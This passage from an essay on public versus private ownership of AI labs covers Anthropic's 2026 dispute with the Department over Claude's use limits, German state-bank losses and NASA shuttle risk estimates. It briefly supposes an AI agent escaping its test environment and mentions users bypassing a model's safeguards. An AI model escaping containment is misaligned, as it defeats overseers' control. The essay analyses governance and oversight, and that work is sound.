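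Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two laws. The older one covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The other, from 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and Congress assigned challenges under it to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the older, narrower law. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read that law as covering a supplier who restricts its product with "noble intentions". The majority said it had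 "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Department can go on excluding Claude.

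### What each side argued

The Department's main argument was that a company should not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic could change a model's safeguards, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He also said Anthropic had proposed that the Department phone for permission whenever it wanted an exception. The radio station WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. Thayer (2026) supported the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that armed forces face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

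Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. It told the Department that it did not object to the operation abroad, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. The D.C. Circuit majority considered this irrelevant, because the Department would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

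Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Anthropic saw this as a reason to keep Claude away from decisions to kill. Two of the appeals judges thought it could justify the Department's distrust, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability could therefore justify caution about every supplier, but it can't explain why the Department excluded only Anthropic. The reason must be the disagreement over terms, the Department's distrust of the company, or, as Lin found, a wish to punish it.

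### A supplier that defended the limits

In the prison example, a private contractor cuts quality and a benevolent government tries to protect that quality. In this case, Anthropic, the private supplier, insisted on two safeguards that the government wanted removed. Amodei could refuse because Anthropic's owners held the residual control rights over what it sold. If the government had owned the lab, Hegseth could have ordered the change and dismissed Amodei if he objected.

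The dispute also shows why Shleifer and Vishny's irrelevance result can fail. In their model, the minister and the manager always agree on a price. Anthropic gave up a large customer rather than agree, so it mattered who controlled Claude.

But private ownership protected only Anthropic's own product. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A government that can punish a private lab this severely already has some of an owner's power over it.

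The Department would also deny that its demand was a cut in quality. In its view, elected officials and the law should set the limits on military force, and Anthropic was trying to take that decision from them. The 1997 model can't settle this dispute because it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as quality. If the restrictions protected the public, the government was acting like an owner with a low μ. If they mainly obstructed legitimate defence, Anthropic was harming society.

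Even on the first view, the dispute is weak evidence of how a state would treat loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems act against everyone's wishes and nobody can stop them. Hegseth and Amodei disagreed mostly about what people may do with a model that obeys them. Armed forces have strong reasons of their own to avoid a model that disobeys, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it. The two issues overlap somewhat, since Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on grounds of reliability, and a commander might accept an unreliable system if he feared that an enemy would field one first.

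In another 2026 dispute, the government was more cautious than the lab. It temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after officials came to believe that users could bypass the model's safeguards, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restriction. An executive order in June had already rejected compulsory licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to let the government examine models before release. A single value of μ can't describe an administration that opposed limits on its own uses of AI while restricting other people's access and choosing to investigate some risks.

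### When governments regulate their own facilities

If the officials who run a state lab care too little about safety, a separate regulator might force them to do better. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) tested how well this works for pollution and drinking water by comparing public and private facilities in the United States. They used records on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013.

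| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| The same facilities committing high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Violators of that act receiving any punishment | 1% less likely |
| Violators of that act receiving a fine | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities' violations of health standards | 14% more |
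| Water utilities committing monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Water utilities that break the rules facing formal enforcement | 3% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to politics. A private utility can often recover compliance costs from customers, while a public one may need elected officials to approve higher charges or taxes. A public utility's managers can also ask those officials to pressure the regulator. Fines deter public utilities less because taxpayers ultimately pay them, and a regulator can hardly shut down a city's water supply.

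All of these reasons could apply to a state lab, especially one the government considered vital to national defence. The monitoring result is the most worrying for AI. A monitoring violation means failing to carry out or report required tests, and a lab that did the same would leave even a well-meaning owner uninformed.

The study is weaker evidence about how dangerous a state lab would be. Regulators can measure pollutants, unlike catastrophic risk, and most of the gaps between public and private utilities are modest. The two groups may also differ in ways the records don't capture, such as the age of their pipes. Many of the public facilities answered to local governments, with state or federal regulators above them. A federal regulator of a federal lab would have to confront its own government, which is probably harder.

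### What voters, courts and legislatures can do

Defenders of public ownership can reply that a government that owns a lab answers to voters, judges and elected legislators, while the head of a private lab answers mainly to shareholders. If officials neglect safety, the public can replace them. This argument is strong when people can see the neglect. For example, voters who learned that the government was using AI to spy on them would know whom to blame.

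Voters have much less evidence for judging the risk of a catastrophe. As with the owner in the earlier example, even ten years without one would barely change a voter's view of how safe a state lab was, and a presidential term lasts only four years.

Elections could even reward the riskier choice. Suppose rapid progress raises a president's chance of re-election from 50 to 55 per cent if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe reduces it to zero. Suppose also that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent if the lab runs at full speed and 0.1 per cent if it runs slowly. Over a four-year term, the president's overall chance of re-election is then 52.8 per cent at full speed and 49.8 per cent at the slower pace.

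Voters behave somewhat like this with natural disasters, which are much easier to understand. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

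Still, voters can have a view about a risk without measuring it. They can elect someone who promises a slower pace or a ban on certain systems, just as an uninformed official can adopt a blanket rule. But if the work was classified, they would find it harder to tell whether the winner had kept the promise.

Courts are better at judging procedure than danger. Lin could decide whether the government had given Anthropic notice and whether it had punished the company for its opinions. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case went on, citing an active military conflict. It later held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would probably defer similarly to an official who approved shorter safety tests at a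 state lab.

The head of a state lab would also have fewer grounds to sue than Anthropic did, because she would have no company to defend or contract to refuse. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Whistle-blower laws protect some disclosures, but someone who thought the tests were too short might struggle to show that anyone had broken a rule.

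Legislators can demand information that voters and judges never see, including classified records, but they often depend on the department they supervise to provide it. The older supply-chain law requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain the decision to Congress. Lin noted that Hegseth's letters to the committees described no alternatives the Department had considered.

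Congress could do more by acting before a dispute starts. It could set a minimum testing period for a state lab, give inspectors a budget that the lab's department does not control, and require them to report directly to congressional committees. It could take these steps without measuring the risk. But to decide how long testing should last, legislators would have to weigh delay against a danger they could estimate no better than the officials they supervise.

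## Have public and private owners behaved differently under risks they could not measure?

If ownership does not matter when nobody can measure a risk, public and private owners in the same business should take about the same amount of that risk. A consistent difference in either direction would be evidence against this claim. The re-solved property-rights model predicts that public managers take less hidden risk because they keep less of the gain.

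AI labs cannot yet provide a test, so the evidence has to come from other industries. Owners' choices while the danger was still hidden are better evidence of how careful they were than their losses, because a careless owner can be lucky for years. State and private banks in Germany could buy the same securities before 2008, so both their choices and their losses can be compared. The American Space Shuttle was a public programme with private contractors, and investigators later reconstructed how each had treated the danger.

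### A gamble open to any large bank

Before the financial crisis, many large banks set up separate companies, called vehicles, that borrowed money for short periods and bought longer-term securities. Most of these securities were bundles of mortgages and other loans, and nearly all had very high credit ratings. The vehicle earned the small difference between the interest it received and the interest it paid. The bank usually promised to lend to its vehicle if other lenders stopped, so the bank would bear the loss if the securities fell in value. Like the imitating fund manager in Foster and Young's theorem, the bank could report steady gains until it suffered a very large loss.

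The gains were small. The American bank Mellon had a vehicle with $3.2 billion in assets that brought in about $3 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the assets. That income would cover a 10 per cent loss only if such losses came no more than once a century.

In *Revenge of the Steamroller*, Arteta, Carey and colleagues used these vehicles to study which banks take this kind of risk. They compared 35 large American and European banks that had at least one vehicle in June 2007 with 113 that had none. The sample included nine Landesbanken, large banks that belong mainly to German states and local savings banks. Six of the nine had a vehicle, compared with 29 of the other 139 banks (21 per cent). After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Arteta and colleagues found that being a Landesbank raised the probability of having a vehicle by 22 to 24 percentage points.

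This is good evidence that ownership matters, because banks made this choice before anyone knew how it would turn out. But private banks also differed greatly from each other. Citigroup, for example, had seven vehicles. Among banks with data on executive pay, those with fairly good pay practices were 22 percentage points less likely to have a vehicle than those with fairly poor ones. Banks without a large shareholder were about 13 percentage points more likely to have a vehicle than banks with one.

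Arteta and colleagues could not tell whether Landesbank managers were hiding the risk from their state owners or the owners had encouraged them to take it. Better inspection would have helped only if the managers were hiding the risk.

### What the German banks lost

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the 29 largest German banks, each with assets of more than €40 billion. Thirteen were state-owned and sixteen were private, including a few cooperatives. For the 25 banks with usable figures, Hau and Thum used press releases and income statements to add up losses and write-downs from January 2007 to September 2008. They also collected the biographies of 593 members of supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee a German company's managers.

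| | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss as a share of assets | 0.43% | 1.70% |
| Average without IKB | 0.43% | 0.93% |
| Median loss as a share of assets | 0.35% | 0.83% |
| Owners' board representatives who had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Those with experience of American financial markets | 21% | 3% |
| Those who were politicians or senior officials | 6% | 48% |

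One bank, IKB, accounts for much of the gap between the averages. Its losses equalled 10 per cent of its assets and more than four times its equity capital. IKB was formally private, but Hau and Thum classed it as state-owned because its largest shareholder was the state bank KfW. Without IKB, state banks still lost about twice as much as private ones relative to their assets. When Hau and Thum adjusted for size in several ways, state banks' losses were roughly two to three times those of private banks, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

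What Hau and Thum counted as losses may also have widened the gap. They recorded a loss of only €1.4 billion for Hypo Real Estate, a private bank, because they left out what it wrote off after buying another bank, Depfa. The German government had to rescue Hypo Real Estate in late 2008 and nationalised it the following year. But Hau and Thum also thought that private banks reported their losses more promptly, which would mean the figures understate what state banks lost.

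### Did inexperienced boards cause the losses?

Hau and Thum suspected that the state banks' boards didn't understand what their managers were buying. They scored each board member on 14 yes-or-no questions, of which three were about education, six about finance experience and five about management experience. The finance questions included whether the person had ever worked in a bank and whether they had traded or invested in financial markets since 1990. A board's score was the average of its members' scores.

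Owners' representatives on private boards met an average of 1.5 of the six finance criteria, while those on state boards met 0.4. Much of the difference came from political appointments. None of the 137 politicians and officials who represented owners had experience in American financial markets, where many of the losses began. A government that appoints such a board makes itself an uninformed owner, even if other people could have judged the risk.

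Hau and Thum found that banks whose boards had more finance experience lost less. A board finance score one standard deviation higher went with losses more than a third lower relative to assets. Education and management experience had no clear effect. But finance experience alone accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in losses, while ownership alone accounted for 28 per cent. Hau and Thum never included both in the same calculation, so they can't say how much the losses of state and private banks would differ if their boards were equally experienced.

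They tried to show that inexperience caused the losses by looking only at the differences in board experience that state ownership and political appointments could predict. This method requires that state ownership affected losses only through the board, which is the point in doubt. Ownership and political appointments were also statistically weak predictors of board experience.

Later research is divided on whether banks with more competent boards do better. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) lists studies from many countries, most of which link competent boards to better results, but concedes that this is not direct evidence of causation. Two studies missing from that list found contrary evidence. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks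 with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that at 200 German cooperative banks, more financial expertise on the board went with more risk and no better performance.

Expertise on a board may therefore reduce risk-taking less than Hau and Thum hoped. Directors who understand a risk can still want to take it, so putting AI experts on the board of a state lab would not necessarily make the lab more careful.

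### Why state banks took more risk, not less

The German results contradict both ownership irrelevance and the re-solved property-rights model, which predicted that state banks would be more careful. That prediction depends on public managers having weaker incentives than private ones, which may not have been true of these banks. Executives at state banks earned only about 9.5 per cent less than those at private banks of similar size, and even that difference could be due to chance. However, Hau and Thum had no data on how far pay depended on profits, which matters more in the model than the level of pay.

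The state banks were also under unusual pressure. German states had long guaranteed the Landesbanken's debts, which let them borrow cheaply. In 2001 the banks learned that they would lose the guarantees, which broke European competition rules, but could keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005. In *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014) found that the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers after 2001, and that this shift was largest among the banks that stood to lose most from the change. They also found that the Landesbanken greatly increased their exposure to the market in which the vehicles borrowed.

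These banks resemble the lab that can repay its funders only by choosing the unsafe project. If they gambled because the guarantees ended, a state lab with a secure budget might behave differently.

The Landesbanken could still hope for a rescue, because their public owners had put almost €9 billion into them between 1991 and 2005, often after large losses. In the 2020 published version of their study, Arteta and colleagues found that well-governed banks generally took less risk, but took more if they had good reason to expect a bailout. Private labs that expect a government rescue could also take more risk.

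### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

NASA owned the Space Shuttle, but private companies built its main parts and did much of the work between flights. The programme therefore shows how public officials and private contractors behaved when neither could measure a danger well. No private shuttle existed for comparison, so we can't tell whether a private owner would have been safer.

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean an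 expected loss of one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the private manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

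These answers differed most within NASA, between the engineers who worked on the engines and the managers they reported to. The private manufacturer's engineers were more optimistic than NASA's engineers but less optimistic than its managers, so whether someone worked for the government or a company does not explain the answers.

Managers defended their confidence by pointing to earlier successful flights. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets, once to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

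NASA treated cracks in the engines' turbine blades similarly. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. A lab could stop counting its near misses in the same way, by deciding that an agent that escapes its test environment has failed only if it does damage outside.

The programme's 24 successful flights before Challenger's last were weak evidence for the managers' figure. Someone who initially thought 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely should have been only 56 per cent confident in the lower figure after those flights. The loss of Challenger should then have made that person almost certain that the engineers were closer to the truth.

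NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. It had lost about 1 flight in 68. The chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right, and 39 per cent if the engineers' was.

Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. A NASA study later put the risk of a loss at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, according to a press report quoted on the space history site collectSPACE. At those odds, NASA had a 7 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Either its crews had been very lucky or the new estimate was too high, and we can't tell which from the flight record alone.

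### How the warnings got lost

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, were worried about the O-rings before Challenger flew. Unusually cold weather was forecast, which would make the rubber slower to seal the joints. The evening before the launch, they argued on a conference call with NASA that the Shuttle should not fly below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which it had flown before. Thiokol's managers supported them at first.

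Officials at NASA's Marshall centre, which oversaw the boosters, objected strongly to this advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The Marshall officials did not pass on Thiokol's original objection to the more senior NASA officials who made the final decision. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position under pressure from Marshall and to satisfy a major customer.

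Unlike in the prison example, the private contractor first advised caution and public officials pushed back. A contractor that depends on one government customer may find it hard to insist on safety, even if its staff know of a danger. Public ownership also did not ensure that the warning reached the people at the top, because the officials between them and the contractor did not pass it on.

Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing during launch. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come loose on many earlier flights and that NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem, much as it had once accepted eroded O-rings. Engineers wanted images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The board also found that schedule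 pressure had returned and that the programme's safety staff lacked independence.

Private companies took on a larger role between the two accidents. From 1996, United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace companies, ran much of the Shuttle's daily work under a single contract. NASA still repeated its mistakes, but this isn't a test of private ownership, because NASA continued to make the main decisions about the foam.

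### How much carries over to AI

The public and private organisations compared here differed in more than ownership. The Landesbanken had different customers and weaker businesses than many private banks, and they were losing their guarantees, so state ownership may not explain their larger losses. A government might take over an AI lab only when it was already failing, or build one for military use, and the lab's later record would then reflect those circumstances as well as its owner. Tracking the same banks over time, as Fischer and colleagues did, can reduce this problem.

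The small number of cases is a harder problem to overcome. Twenty-five banks in one country, hit by one crisis, provide less evidence than 25 independent experiments would, and the Shuttle was a single programme.

For AI, it matters even more that both dangers became visible. The banks' gamble failed within a few years, and Hau and Thum could add up the losses in euros. Researchers comparing AI labs might never have such figures. In a hypothetical case, five private labs each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and five state labs each have a 0.1 per cent chance. If the first five catastrophes all happened at private labs, researchers could be fairly confident that private labs were riskier, because this would happen only 3 per cent of the time if the two groups were equally risky. But five catastrophes at private labs would take about a century, and any one of them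 might make it impossible to continue the comparison.

Bankers and engineers could also learn from disasters because most people survived them. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's later knowledge to estimate how the shuttle's risk had changed over the programme. The risk barely fell in the first 25 flights, and fell significantly only after events such as the loss of Challenger and Columbia had exposed its main causes. Over the whole programme, it fell by a factor of almost ten. An AI lab could learn from a limited catastrophe in the same way, but not from one that killed everyone.

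Labs also change their products much faster than NASA did. Cross and Vesely (2018) point out in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed significantly more often on their early flights than risk models predicted. These risk models usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and use have removed many of the early faults. A lab that replaces its leading AI model several times a year may never use one long enough to reach that stage.

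These limits weaken the cases as evidence of how well owners correct their mistakes, but matter less for how owners behave before a disaster. In 2006 the boards of the Landesbanken had years of steady income from their vehicles, and in 1985 NASA's managers had an unbroken run of successful flights. The owner of a frontier lab that has never caused a catastrophe could just as easily mistake that record for proof of safety.

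Even after a disaster, owners may fix only the fault that caused it. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger but went on to accept the falling foam. Germany passed a law in 2009 requiring supervisory boards to have the knowledge they need for their work, but the regulator has since rejected very few candidates. When Hau and colleagues scored the boards again in 2023, those of public banks had improved only slightly and still had much less experience in finance and management than those of private banks.
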